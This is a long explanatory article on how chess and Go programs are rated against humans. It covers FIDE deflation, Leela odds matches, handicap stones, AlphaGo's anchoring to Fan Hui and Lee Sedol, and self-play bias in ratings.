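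Strong players meet few beginners, so deflation would take longest to reach them, but Sonas thought it already had. The number of players rated 2600 or more fell from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023, and most groups of masters below them were also shrinking, while the whole pool grew. Deflation would produce a decline across so many groups, though the decline doesn't prove that a given rating had become harder to reach, because fewer people may have been playing at that level.

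In March 2024, FIDE compressed the ratings below 2000 to undo this damage, adding about 70 million points to the system. Sonas estimated that deflation had removed about 110 million, and expected from simulations that the change would repair about two thirds of the damage. Sonas's proposal left higher ratings unchanged, partly to avoid disturbing title requirements. To slow further deflation, FIDE now calculates first ratings as if each newcomer had also drawn two games with opponents rated 1800, and it raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400.

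The evidence since then is mixed. Vlad Ghita, writing as vladchess in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, found that the average FIDE rating fell by about a point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, and took this as proof that deflation continued. But a falling average is weak evidence of deflation, because new players can also lower it. About 3,500 joined a list of around 500,000 each month. If they entered 150 points below the average, they would have lowered it by about a point a month even if every existing player was correctly rated. A better test would repeat Sonas's comparison of expected and actual scores.

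Ghita's later work deals with lost contact between countries. More than 80 per cent of FIDE-rated games in 2025 were between players from the same federation, according to Ghita, in *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, an article that also promotes a book on the subject. From nearly 200,000 games between federations, Ghita estimated how far each country's players outperformed or fell short of their ratings:

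| Country | Performance against foreigners, relative to rating |
|---|---|
| Vietnam | +101 |
| China | +100 |
| Uzbekistan | +96 |
| Austria | −64 |
| Switzerland | −64 |

If these estimates are right, a Vietnamese player should score about 72 per cent against an Austrian with the same rating. Players who only play at home would never notice. Regan explains in his University at Buffalo lecture notes that the ratings in one part of the world could all be 200 points too low and still work, as long as that part remained isolated. CCRL's blitz and slower lists are isolated from each other in the same way, but FIDE publishes its separate pools as one list.

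Researchers disagree most about the highest human ratings, where comparisons with engines usually start. Regan judged that these ratings had been remarkably stable from the late 1970s until sometime between 2011 and 2015, with far less inflation than the 150 points commonly alleged. ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, from August 2026, cites computer analysis of moves to argue that a 2700 player today is as strong as a 2700 player was in 1971. ChessBase's *The Elo ratings* reports that players with similar ratings began to make smaller errors after FIDE lowered its minimum rating to 1600 in 2004. This suggests deflation, though better preparation with computers could also explain the smaller errors.

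ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026), which rates players by analysing their moves, gives most leading players much higher ratings than FIDE does. In November 2026 it put Javokhir Sindarov at 2898, where FIDE had 2778. The difference varied widely between players. It was 221 points for Denis Lazavik, 49 for Caruana and 17 for Carlsen, while Nakamura's XPAR rating was 10 points below his FIDE one. A uniform difference would mean little, because a scale based on moves also needs an anchor. The variation means that either FIDE's scale is less consistent among elite players than its small error margins suggest, or move analysis measures something different from what results measure.

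In December 2026 Carlsen's rating was at its lowest since November 2010. According to ChessBase, he had lost almost 20 points in one part of an event in Budapest. An engine list anchored to his rating would have had to lower its engines' ratings too, whether he had played worse or the rating scale had shifted.

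## Can handicap games tie engine ratings back to humans?

Engine and human ratings can share a scale only if game results connect the two pools. Ordinary games no longer do, because the human loses nearly every time. Some testers have instead looked for an intermediary program, one that can stand in for a human or that was rated in games against humans. Others have given the human odds, such as an extra knight, until the scores are close enough to measure.

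### A slowed engine in place of a grandmaster

In June 2021 Kaufman, the grandmaster who worked on Komodo, published estimates of the ratings that engines would earn in fast games against humans rated from about 2200 to 2900. He based the estimates on games without human players. The engines played 200-game matches against Leela Chess Zero, which ran on an ordinary processor instead of its usual graphics card and searched only about ten positions a second. Kaufman thought this made it a good stand-in for a top human, since both occasionally blunder tactically in fast games.

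Kaufman's main aim was to correct the spread of the ratings. When two conventional engines meet, one extra ply of search gives a large advantage, as Tomic had complained in 2000. Leela searches differently, so the extra ply gains less against it, and the ratings came out much closer together than on ordinary engine lists. Kaufman set the overall level by fixing Leela's rating at 3100, which made the list fairly consistent with some engines' results against people.

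| Engine | Blitz, 3'+2" | Rapid, 15'+10" |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 13 | 3594 | 3412 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3450 | 3322 |
| Leela on a processor | 3100 | 3100 |
| Rybka 2.3.2a | 3095 | 2953 |
| Fruit 2.2.1 | 2987 | 2777 |
| Zahak 3.0 | 2750 | 2536 |

The other engines have lower ratings in rapid, although they play better with more time. Leela gained about 160 points on them in the slower games. Based on more than thirty years of games between engines and strong players, Kaufman judged that humans gain a similar amount, probably 100 to 200 points.

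The ratings at the top are imprecise. Stockfish 13's 494-point rating lead in blitz implies that Leela scored about 11 points in 200 games. If those 11 points came from draws, chance could easily have made the total 7 or 15, which would correspond to rating leads of 576 or 436.

Uri Blass doubted that Leela imitates humans well. He suspected that it is better than people in the opening and worse in the endgame. Kaufman agreed that Leela was not a great imitator, but argued that conventional engines were much worse because they never make shallow blunders. He expected Leela to produce the right spread of ratings even if it favoured some engines over others. A year later, in *Humanized Engine Rating List*, Kaufman (2022) conceded that using Leela had severely contracted the rating differences, perhaps more than human opponents would justify, and that the ratings at the bottom were too high.

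### Two ratings for one network

A program can also earn a rating directly by playing people online. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a neural network of 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish 16 would evaluate every legal move. The network plays the move with the best prediction, without searching ahead. In blitz games on Lichess, it earned a rating of 2895 when it played only humans and 2299 when it played only bots (accounts run by programs).

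Ruoss and colleagues offered three explanations for the 596-point difference and left the question open. The network tends to dither in overwhelmingly winning positions, where many moves have almost the same predicted value. Humans usually resign such positions, while bots play on and sometimes avoid losing. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably than people do. Finally, most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the ratings in the two groups may not be comparable.

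How to convert ratings depends on which explanation is correct. If the two groups are just miscalibrated, other programs should show a similar difference, and one correction might work for all of them. But if the network does better against people than against programs of equal strength, no single number describes its strength, and a correction worked out for this network would be wrong for others.

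The choice between the two ratings also determines the rating of every other program in the study. The researchers ran a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games, and anchored it to the network's rating against bots. Stockfish 16, with about 1.5 seconds a move, came out at 2935. If they had used the network's rating against humans instead, the same games would have put Stockfish at 3531.

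Some independent evidence suggests that Lichess ratings are too low for bots. In *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, Kaufman (2021) discussed the problem with Amanj Sherwany, who wrote the engine Zahak. Zahak's blitz rating was about 2400 on Lichess, while CCRL gave it 3270 on weaker hardware. Sherwany explained that humans usually chose unrated games against Zahak, so it mostly played other bots, many of which ran Stockfish. Most of the Stockfish bots were rated only around 2600.

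A better link between human and engine ratings would be a program that earned its rating against people and that testers could easily copy. In the discussion with Kaufman, Ferdy suggested the Maia bots, which imitate human players. One was rated 1458 after 90,109 blitz games, and another was rated 1774 after 42,046. Both run on Leela's software with published networks and examine one position per move, so testers can run the same programs. However, the bots would connect to an engine list only near its bottom. The rating gap between there and Stockfish would still depend on games between engines, and so on the spread that Kaufman was trying to correct.

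Ferdy also found a stronger candidate, MiniHuman, with a rating of 2433. It had played only seven blitz games against another bot, but 24 of its 141 opponents had broken the site's rules. (Lichess refunds points lost to such players.)

The Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates engines from controlled matches, has been working from the other direction by running engines as bots on Lichess. From their results it derived a formula:

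Lichess rating ≈ index rating / 1.8225 + 987

A gap of 400 points on the index therefore shrinks to about 219 on Lichess, and the stronger side's expected score falls from 91 to 78 per cent. The table compares the formula with some of the blitz ratings the bots had earned by 19 May 2026.

| Program | Index | Lichess predicted by the formula | Actual Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 987 | 446 |
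| Laura 1.1.0 | 1423 | 1768 | 1679 |
| Zeppelin 1.4.0 | 2217 | 2203 | 1961 |
| Sykora 0.2.1 | 2484 | 2350 | 2521 |
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 3517 | 2917 | 2888 |
| Stockfish 18 | 3582 | 2952 | 2981 |

The formula fits the strongest engines to within 30 points, but it misses Zeppelin by 242 points and Sykora by 171 in the opposite direction. The project has not adopted it, citing several reasons for caution. If these bots mostly play other bots, as Zahak did, the formula ties engine ratings to Lichess's bot ratings, which may differ from its human ratings by hundreds of points.

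### Playing without a knight

Handicap games can compare a human with an engine directly, without intermediate opponents. If a grandmaster with an extra knight scores about 50 per cent against an engine, a short match measures the difference between them fairly well. Chess players often gave odds in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Go players still give handicap stones.

Most of the recent evidence comes from versions of Leela that play on Lichess. The earliest, LeelaKnightOdds, relied on contempt, a setting that makes the engine choose moves as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated its strength in early 2024 from its games against people. Playing without one knight, it performed at about 2630 on FIDE's scale in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. In bullet, at one minute plus one second a move, it won 178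 games, drew two and lost none, so even with the handicap it was too strong to place on the human scale.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that with contempt alone, Leela's play worsened quickly as the developers removed more material. When a bishop was missing, Leela often played as though it were still on the board. Volunteers therefore trained new networks specifically for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes the first big test, an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The best previous result at this speed was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses across three matches against grandmasters.

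Stronger players followed. The last column of the table applies the Elo formula to Leela's score.

| Date | Opponent | Odds | Human's clock | Leela's score | Leela's implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15'+10" | 15/18 | +280 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid | 1½/4 | −89 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 3'+2" | 8/10 | +241 |
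| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | Classical | 3½/8 | −44 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3'+2" | 8½/9 | +492 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3'+2" | 14/16 | +338 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3'+2" | 9½/14 | +130 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3'+1" | 14/34 | −62 |

According to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Liang, rated 2687 by FIDE, was the highest-rated player on record to have taken knight odds from an engine. He won one game and drew three in the slower part of the match, but lost six and drew four when each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) concluded that even strong players needed longer time controls to compete, and Benjamin agreed to play eight classical games over three days.

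Benjamin won the first two games and the match. In the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Blass (2025) and Kaufman examined the Leela team's decision after the third game to raise the engine's search limit from 20,000 positions a move to 30,000. Leela outscored Benjamin in the remaining games. Even at the higher limit, it spent only about a second and a half on each move. Leela also did better without its kingside knight than without its queenside one, so "knight odds" covers two handicaps of different sizes.

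Nakamura's match was informal. He planned three games, but after winning the first and losing the next two, he kept playing to try for a second win and didn't get one. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman (2025) thought Nakamura had resigned some games early because he didn't want to spend minutes fighting for a draw. Kaufman suggested that 13–3 might have been a fairer score, which would reduce Leela's implied lead from 338 points to 255. Other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4 per cent in 80 games without a win.

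Nakamura expected the rook handicap to matter more than it did. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports seven wins for Leela, two for Nakamura and five draws, even though Nakamura had White in eight of the 14 games. Leela also had a faster graphics card by then, but Kaufman thought this helped only a little.

### A slow tournament at rook odds

The largest slow event took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 19 players who met at a chess club and played on Lichess, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. The organisers paid prize money for wins and draws so that people would play seriously, and having everyone in one room ruled out secret engine help. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card.

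In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Against opponents whose ratings averaged 2166, that score gives a performance rating of 2321. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 110 points either way. The opponents' ratings add some uncertainty too, because 12 of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings.

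Leela's performance rating also depended on its opponents. It was 2417 against the nine titled players and about 2210 in the other 14 games. Chance could explain the difference in so few games, but according to Leela Chess Zero, the odds bots normally get higher performance ratings against stronger players. Leela's settings assume an opponent strong enough to score 50 per cent with the extra material, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on. If 2000-rated players can draw by repeating moves, results against a field of them will underestimate the engine's strength.

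The same account compares this event with LeelaRookOdds' blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50.

| Games at rook odds | Opponents' average | Wins | Draws | Losses | Leela's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, mostly 3'+2" | 2714 | 39 | 11 | 9 | 2909 |
| Classical, 90'+30" | 2166 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |

On these figures, Leela performed 588 points worse in the slower games. But the blitz opponents were also far stronger, and stronger opponents tend to raise the bots' performance. Counting only the titled players from Jerusalem reduces the difference to 492 points. That is close to the 500 points that the Leela Chess Zero project gives as the usual estimate of how much better humans play at classical speed than in blitz.

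Kaufman explained in 2021 why extra time helps a human more at odds than in even games. He guessed that going from 3'+2" to 15'+10" adds about 260 rating points to a human's strength and about 100 to a conventional engine's, so in even games the human gains 160 points on the engine. An engine that is a knight down benefits less from the extra time, so the human gains nearly the full 260. Organisers can therefore balance a match by changing the clock as well as the material. For Nakamura at knight odds, Kaufman suggested 10'+5".

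### Queen for knight

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the rules and results. Leela always had White, and each attempt had to fit within 16 hours. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, played at three minutes a game with no increment, so Kaufman allowed an extra second a move. Titled players then played more than 400 more games before Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize. He had a losing score on the first day but finished 20–14 overall. The next closest was the International Master Felix Xie, who scored 25–32.

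Leela's performance rating in the games at 3'+1" was about 2614 using its opponents' FIDE classical ratings, 2582 using their FIDE blitz ratings, 2860 using their Lichess ratings and 3036 using their Chess.com ratings. The same games therefore gave ratings up to 454 points apart, depending on which human rating pool was used.

Experience with the bot also affected the results. Xiong said that many one-minute games against Leela without its queen had been good practice. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a Lichess user describes finding opening lines by trial and error that beat the knight-odds bot. Blass argued that the best player in normal chess is not necessarily the best in bullet at huge odds, where mouse speed matters. A rating earned in normal chess may therefore be a poor measure of the human's strength in these games.

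Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected that blitz proves nothing because people blunder so easily at that speed. Kaufman replied in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that titled players would rarely play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in slow games. He expected the bot to perform several hundred points lower at long time controls. Shortly after Xiong's win, Kaufman announced another $300 challenge, in which Leela would play without either knight at three minutes per side with no increment.

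### From odds to a rating

Suppose Leela without a knight performs at a rating of R, and removing the knight lowers its rating by V. Its rating in normal chess would then be R + V. The matches give estimates of R, but V is harder to find.

Games between humans give some idea of how many rating points a handicap is worth. In a post quoted in the forum thread *Chess*, Kaufman put the value of a knight at around 1,000 points when the player receiving it is near International Master level. The knight is worth less at lower levels. Kaufman, rated about 2400, broke even when he gave knight odds to students rated around 1800, which makes the knight worth about 600 points. The difference makes sense because a strong player will usually convert an extra knight into a win, while a beginner may soon lose it again.

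After Jerusalem, Leela Chess Zero estimated that a 2600 grandmaster would break even at knight odds in classical games. For blitz, Nakamura's match gives a performance of about 3140 if his rating is taken as 2800. Adding the two values of a knight gives:

| Basis for R | R | R + 600 | R + 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, estimated break-even | 2600 | 3200 | 3600 |
| Blitz, Nakamura's 16 games | 3140 | 3740 | 4140 |

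The estimate of 3600 is close to the ratings on CCRL's slower list, but another defensible choice of V would have given 3200. Neither value of V comes from players as strong as Leela. If a knight is worth more rating points to stronger players, it may be worth more than 1,000 points to an engine.

Comparing different handicaps doesn't give a reliable rating for an engine playing without one. Leela Chess Zero estimates that a missing knight is worth about 3 times as much as a missing pawn in front of the king's bishop, a rook 4 times and a queen 8 times. In classical games, a human needs a rating of about 2400 to break even against an engine missing a rook, and about 2600 if it is missing a knight, so one such pawn is worth about 200 points. For Nakamura in blitz, the difference between the two handicaps was similar, at 208 points. Extrapolating from the classical ratings to no handicap gives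 an engine rating of about 3200. But this assumes that each pawn is worth the same however few are missing, and games against humans can't test that for handicaps much smaller than a knight, because even the world's best players would soon be losing nearly every game.

Engines could fill in the missing part. A tester could have Leela play engines of intermediate strength with and without its knight and measure how many rating points the handicap takes away. Kaufman reports that bots trained on human games play with an extra piece about as well as humans of equal strength, so they could connect the lower end of this chain of opponents to humans. But the upper part would still consist of games between engines, so the measured value of the knight would depend on how widely those games spread the ratings.

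The odds bots and the normal engine are also different players. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, networks trained for particular odds were much stronger at them than Leela with contempt alone. The bots also avoid exchanges, because being behind nine pieces to eight is less serious than being behind five to four. Such improvements raise R without making the engine better at normal chess, so anyone who kept V fixed would wrongly conclude that the normal engine had improved. The bots can also change between matches, as when Benjamin's opponent was given a higher search limit.

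Kaufman was nearly certain that the knight-odds network would win every normal game against any human, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands. One draw in 5,000 games would mean a gap of 1,600 rating points, putting Leela at 4400 against a 2800 player. One draw in 1,000 would mean a gap of about 1,320. No one is going to play enough games to determine which draw rate is right.

In the discussion De Billoëz started, Kominek said people often want a 2800 engine to be an even match for Caruana, but rating systems don't inherently provide this. A large sponsor might make more games possible. De Billoëz wanted such games to restrict engines as well, by removing their tablebases and limiting their opening theory to what a grandmaster knows.

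The odds matches set a minimum for Leela's strength, because losing a piece can't help it. In blitz, LeelaRookOdds performed at 2909, give or take roughly 90 points, against top grandmasters, so Leela must be stronger than that with all its pieces. Nakamura failed to break even at 3'+2" with an extra rook. Leela's advantage is smaller in classical games. Benjamin, with an extra knight, narrowly beat it, and the results in Jerusalem suggest that an extra rook is about enough for an International Master rated 2400 to break even. These comparisons measure the gap in pieces, so they don't depend on how many rating points a knight is worth.

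## How were Go programs rated once professionals could not beat them?

DeepMind placed AlphaGo on the human rating scale by using one professional's rating as a reference point. In October 2015 the program played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) combined these games with a tournament between programs at five seconds a move. They used Coulom's program BayesElo to calculate all the ratings together, and anchored the scale by fixing Fan Hui's rating at 2908, his rating at the time on the website Go Ratings.

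| Player | Rating | Rating with four extra stones |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 3140 | – |
| Fan Hui (anchor) | 2908 | – |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 2890 | – |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 | 2526 |
| Zen | 1888 | 2413 |
| Pachi | 1298 | 1756 |
| Fuego | 1148 | – |
| GNU Go | 431 | – |

Only ten games connected the programs to the human scale. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in five formal games and 3–2 in five faster, informal ones. DeepMind counted all ten and ignored the difference in thinking time. A score of 8–2 corresponds to a lead of 241 points, which would put AlphaGo at 3149, close to the published figure. The formal games alone would have set no upper limit on AlphaGo's lead, so the estimate depends heavily on Fan Hui's two wins. By a rough calculation, an 8–2 score over ten games is compatible with anything from equal strength to a lead of nearly 490 points.

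Fan Hui's rating, which DeepMind used as the anchor, also changed. In a forum post from mid-2016, Uberdude gave it as 2984 and thought even that might be a bit too high. If DeepMind had used 2984, every program in the table would have been rated 76 points higher.

### Stones and compensation points

Go players can use handicaps to measure a difference in strength, even when one side would win every game without them. In a game without a handicap, Black moves first, so White receives compensation points, called komi, which were 7.5 in DeepMind's games. In a handicap game, Black starts with two or more stones on the board, White moves next, and White normally gets no komi. If the players adjust the handicap until each wins about half the games, the number of stones measures the difference in their strength.

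Silver and colleagues count a handicap of K stones as K − ½ free moves without komi and K − 1 with it. The komi of 7.5 points therefore offsets half a move, so a whole free move is worth about 15 points. Two handicap stones without komi give Black a head start of roughly 22 points.

AlphaGo, running on one machine, won 494 of 495 even games against other programs, a score too lopsided to measure the difference in strength well. DeepMind therefore also played games in which AlphaGo's opponents received four handicap stones. With these, Crazy Stone won 23 per cent of its games, Zen won 14 per cent and Pachi won 1 per cent. DeepMind kept the komi in these games because AlphaGo had learned to evaluate positions only with a komi of 7.5, so the four stones were worth three free moves.

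The extra stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458, or 199, 175 and 153 points per free move. The stronger programs gained more from the same handicap, much as a knight is worth more rating points to a master than to a club player. The paper equates one amateur rank on the KGS server with about 230 points. A stone evidently has no fixed value in rating points.

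Even within this tournament, the ratings did not quite match the individual results. AlphaGo won 77 per cent of the games in which it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones. That implies a lead of 210 points, but the table has them 364 apart because the ratings were fitted to all the games together.

The winning margin can't replace a handicap as a measure of the gap in strength between players. In May 2017 Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first of three games against AlphaGo by half a point, the smallest possible margin. At the press conference afterwards, transcribed by Sohu Sports (2017), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explained that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. David Silver, who led the project, added that it may give up points to remove a risk that looks very small. A half-point loss to AlphaGo is therefore little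 indication of how close the loser came to winning.

### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind named its later versions after their opponents or online accounts. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against leading professionals around the start of 2017. It then beat Ke Jie 3–0, as Meng reported in *AlphaGo vanquishes world's top Go player, marking AI's superiority*. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and its final version trained for 40 days.

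*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., October 2017) rated all four versions of AlphaGo on an extension of the 2016 scale.

| Version | Rating | Gain on the version before | Results against professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | – | Fan Hui, 5–0 and 3–2 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | 595 | Lee Sedol, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | 1,119 | Online, 60–0; Ke Jie, 3–0 |
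| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | 327 | None |

These ratings came from another tournament at five seconds a move. DeepMind kept the 2016 ratings of AlphaGo Fan, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GNU Go fixed and included the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. The paper lists no other results against humans in the calculation.

Lee Sedol's single win linked this scale to human ratings, as Fan Hui's two wins had done earlier. Lee's rating on Go Ratings was 3518 in March 2016, according to a participant in the forum discussion *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!*. Adding the 241 points that a 4–1 score implies gives 3759, close to AlphaGo Lee's published 3739. Five games are too few for a precise figure, since the same score could easily come from a player 90 points weaker than Lee Sedol or one 570 points stronger.

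Ratings above 3739 are based on games between programs. AlphaGo Zero's rating is 1,667 points above Lee Sedol's, and 1,446 of those points are its lead over AlphaGo Lee. The blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017) accepted the whole difference without question and used the lead of over 1,500 points over the best humans as one measure of how great the achievement was.

Master's 60–0 result against human players suggests a rating of at least about 4000. Sixty straight wins would be unlikely if its true chance of winning each game were below 95 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 500 points over opponents rated around 3500. Master's published rating is 858 points above that minimum, which is consistent with the human games but not confirmed by them.

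The step from Lee to Master is the largest on the scale and probably the hardest to measure. At a gap of 1,119 points, AlphaGo Lee would be expected to win about one game in 630, so chance and BayesElo's starting assumptions could have a large influence on the estimate. The last step is much better supported. Zero beat Master 89–11 in a match with two hours a side, which corresponds to a lead of 363 points, not far from the 327 in the fast tournament. (Zero's well-known 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee involved a smaller network trained for only three days.)

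DeepMind (2017) showed all these programs on one bar chart, from Crazy Stone at about 1900 to AlphaGo Zero at over 5000. The chart does not show that the evidence linking these ratings to human strength is weaker for the higher-rated programs.

### Why self-play can overstate progress

A new version of a program has usually learned from games against versions much like itself. Some of what it learns will help against any opponent, but some will help only against opponents that share its predecessor's weaknesses. The score between the two versions doesn't separate these gains. If both versions misjudge the same kind of position, neither will exploit the other's mistake, so it won't affect their ratings.

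AlphaGo Zero's training selected networks for their success against their predecessors. DeepMind tested each candidate network in 400 games against the best one so far and promoted it if it won more than 55 per cent of them, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 rating points. Suppose a program earned forty such promotions, but only half of each gain carried over to other opponents. The gains measured in the test matches would add up to 1,400 points, but the program would be only 700 points stronger against unrelated opponents.

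The overstatement can be much greater. In the March 2016 forum discussion, Petr Baudiš, who co-wrote Pachi, said that a version winning 75 per cent of games against its predecessor might score only 52 per cent against a third program that had been evenly matched with that predecessor. The gain would then be 14 rating points instead of 191. Baudiš expected the effect to be weaker in very strong programs but had no data on them.

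Gains in self-play do sometimes carry over to games against people. In a message quoted second-hand in the same discussion, DeepMind's Aja Huang reported that Crazy Stone and Zen improved by at least 80 per cent in self-play after adding neural networks that suggest moves. This apparently means that they won that share of games against their old versions. Both also rose by one rank against people on KGS. An 80 per cent score corresponds to 241 points and a KGS rank to about 230, so in this case the gain in self-play was close to the gain against people. Huang still agreed that people should be cautious about self-play results.

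The discussion had started with a photograph of a slide from one of Silver's lectures. The slide seems to have put the version that beat Lee Sedol at roughly 4500, with a warning that the ratings were based on self-play. If that rating had been right on the human scale, AlphaGo would have had only about one chance in 60 of losing even one of its five games to Lee. By October 2017 the same version was rated 3739. DeepMind wrote in its paper that without the two human matches, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". The correction of about 750 points is the best available indication of the size of that bias, though the 4500 figure was read off a bar chart.

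Two matches against humans could lower the ratings of the versions that played in them. They could affect the ratings of Master and Zero much less, because those programs' leads over AlphaGo Lee were still measured only in games between related programs.

At a 2017 press conference after Ke Jie's first game, DeepMind's Silver described Master as considerably stronger "at least in self-play" and said the team had come to find out whether it really was. Hassabis said that self-play would not expose AlphaGo's weaknesses and that DeepMind needed the world's best players for that. His example was Lee's win in the fourth game, which had revealed a gap in AlphaGo's knowledge. In *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, wineandgolover reported Huang's June 2016 claim that the newest version answered Lee's key move correctly, but finding other weaknesses would take more opponents.

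### Stones between versions

DeepMind also measured its versions in handicap stones. Okun, reporting from the Ke Jie match for the American Go E-Journal, gave the figures from a talk by Silver. The table compares them with the published ratings.

| Stronger program | Weaker program | Stones given | Rating gap | Points per stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Crazy Stone | 4 | 1,215 | 304 |
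| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Fan | 3 | 595 | 198 |
| AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Lee | 3 | 1,119 | 373 |

The last two steps are equal in stones, but one is nearly twice as large as the other in rating points. In the forum thread *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, pookpooi (2017) noticed the high number of points per stone and recalculated Master's rating using KGS's 230 points a rank. The result was around 4400, over 400 points below DeepMind's figure. But pookpooi thought a stone might reasonably be worth more points at higher levels, so the calculation doesn't prove that Master's rating was too high.

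If the stones were worth the same as between humans, AlphaGo Master would have been ten stones stronger than programs already ranked 6-dan amateur. Silver warned that they might not be. Professionals suggested this could be because AlphaGo plays slowly when ahead. A version that receives three stones starts far ahead, so it may make safe, small moves and let its opponent catch up, while a human might keep more of the lead. Another forum member reported that Silver repeated the warning the next day, adding that AlphaGo might have learned to exploit weaknesses in its older versions that humans don't have.

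A handicap match against Ke Jie would have avoided these problems, and several forum members asked for one. One had proposed the traditional format in 2016, in which the loser of each game takes an extra stone in the next until the games are evenly matched. The same member said a 7–0 score would be useless information, but any Go player would understand a five-stone difference. DeepMind played Ke Jie only in games without a handicap and then retired AlphaGo from competition.

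### Public servers and KataGo

Other programmers could still compare their work on the Computer Go Server, where programs connect over the internet and play each other automatically. Anyone can enter a program they have written, so the games are not limited to closely related programs. For the full-size board, the server anchors its ratings to an old version of GNU Go, which it fixes at 1800. DeepMind's 2016 tournament had rated a similar version at 431. The same program may therefore be rated well over 1,000 points higher on the server than on DeepMind's scale.

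GNU Go is also so weak by modern standards that only a long chain of intermediate programs connects it to the top of the list.

KataGo, which David Wu released as open-source software in 2019, is the most widely used strong Go program today. Volunteers contribute computing power for its training, and the project's website rates each new network from games against other networks from the same training run. The scale starts near zero with a network that plays at random. By 2025 the strongest networks were rated around 14,000.

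That figure can't be compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5185, let alone with a professional's rating. KataGo's training pool includes no humans, and its zero point is random play, which is far weaker than any human beginner. The ratings also accumulate over a long series of networks trained on closely related games, where self-play exaggerates gains most. At KGS's 230 points per rank, 14,000 points would equal about 61 ranks, but the entire human range from beginner to top amateur has fewer than 40.

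KataGo's ratings show whether the latest network beats earlier ones, which is what the project needs. They are a less reliable guide to how KataGo would do against unfamiliar opponents, and some much weaker players have beaten it with strategies designed to do so.

### Professionals who took stones

Until 2016 the human normally gave the handicap. That summer Uberdude reported that Zen had beaten Takemiya Yoko, a 6-dan professional, after receiving two stones, a first for a commercially available program. Within two years the leading programs were giving stones to the world's best players. In January 2018 Fine Art, developed by the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie two stones and won.

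Lee Sedol's last match as a professional, in December 2019, used a version of the traditional format. He played HanDol, a program from the South Korean company NHN, and the result of each game determined the handicap in the next.

| Date | Handicap | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2019 | Two stones for Lee | Lee Sedol |
| 19 December 2019 | None | HanDol |
| 21 December 2019 | Two stones for Lee | HanDol |

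Lee still gave HanDol 7.5 points of komi in the handicap games, so by the rule in DeepMind's 2016 paper, his two stones were worth one free move, or about 15 points, compared with a move and a half in an ordinary two-stone game. He won the first game after HanDol overlooked a capture, and lost the other. These results suggest that the handicap was not wildly too large or too small, but two games are too few to show more.

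Experience with a program can also change the handicap a person needs. According to computer-go.info, a website that records games between people and programs, someone who keeps playing the same program can improve against it by nine stones or more. In 1995 two of three trainee professionals lost to HandTalk after giving it 13 stones. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur many ranks weaker than the trainees, gave it 20 stones and won, though he may have played a weaker version. Modern programs are far harder to exploit, but a professional who had practised against one at a fixed handicap might still do better than one playing it for the first time.

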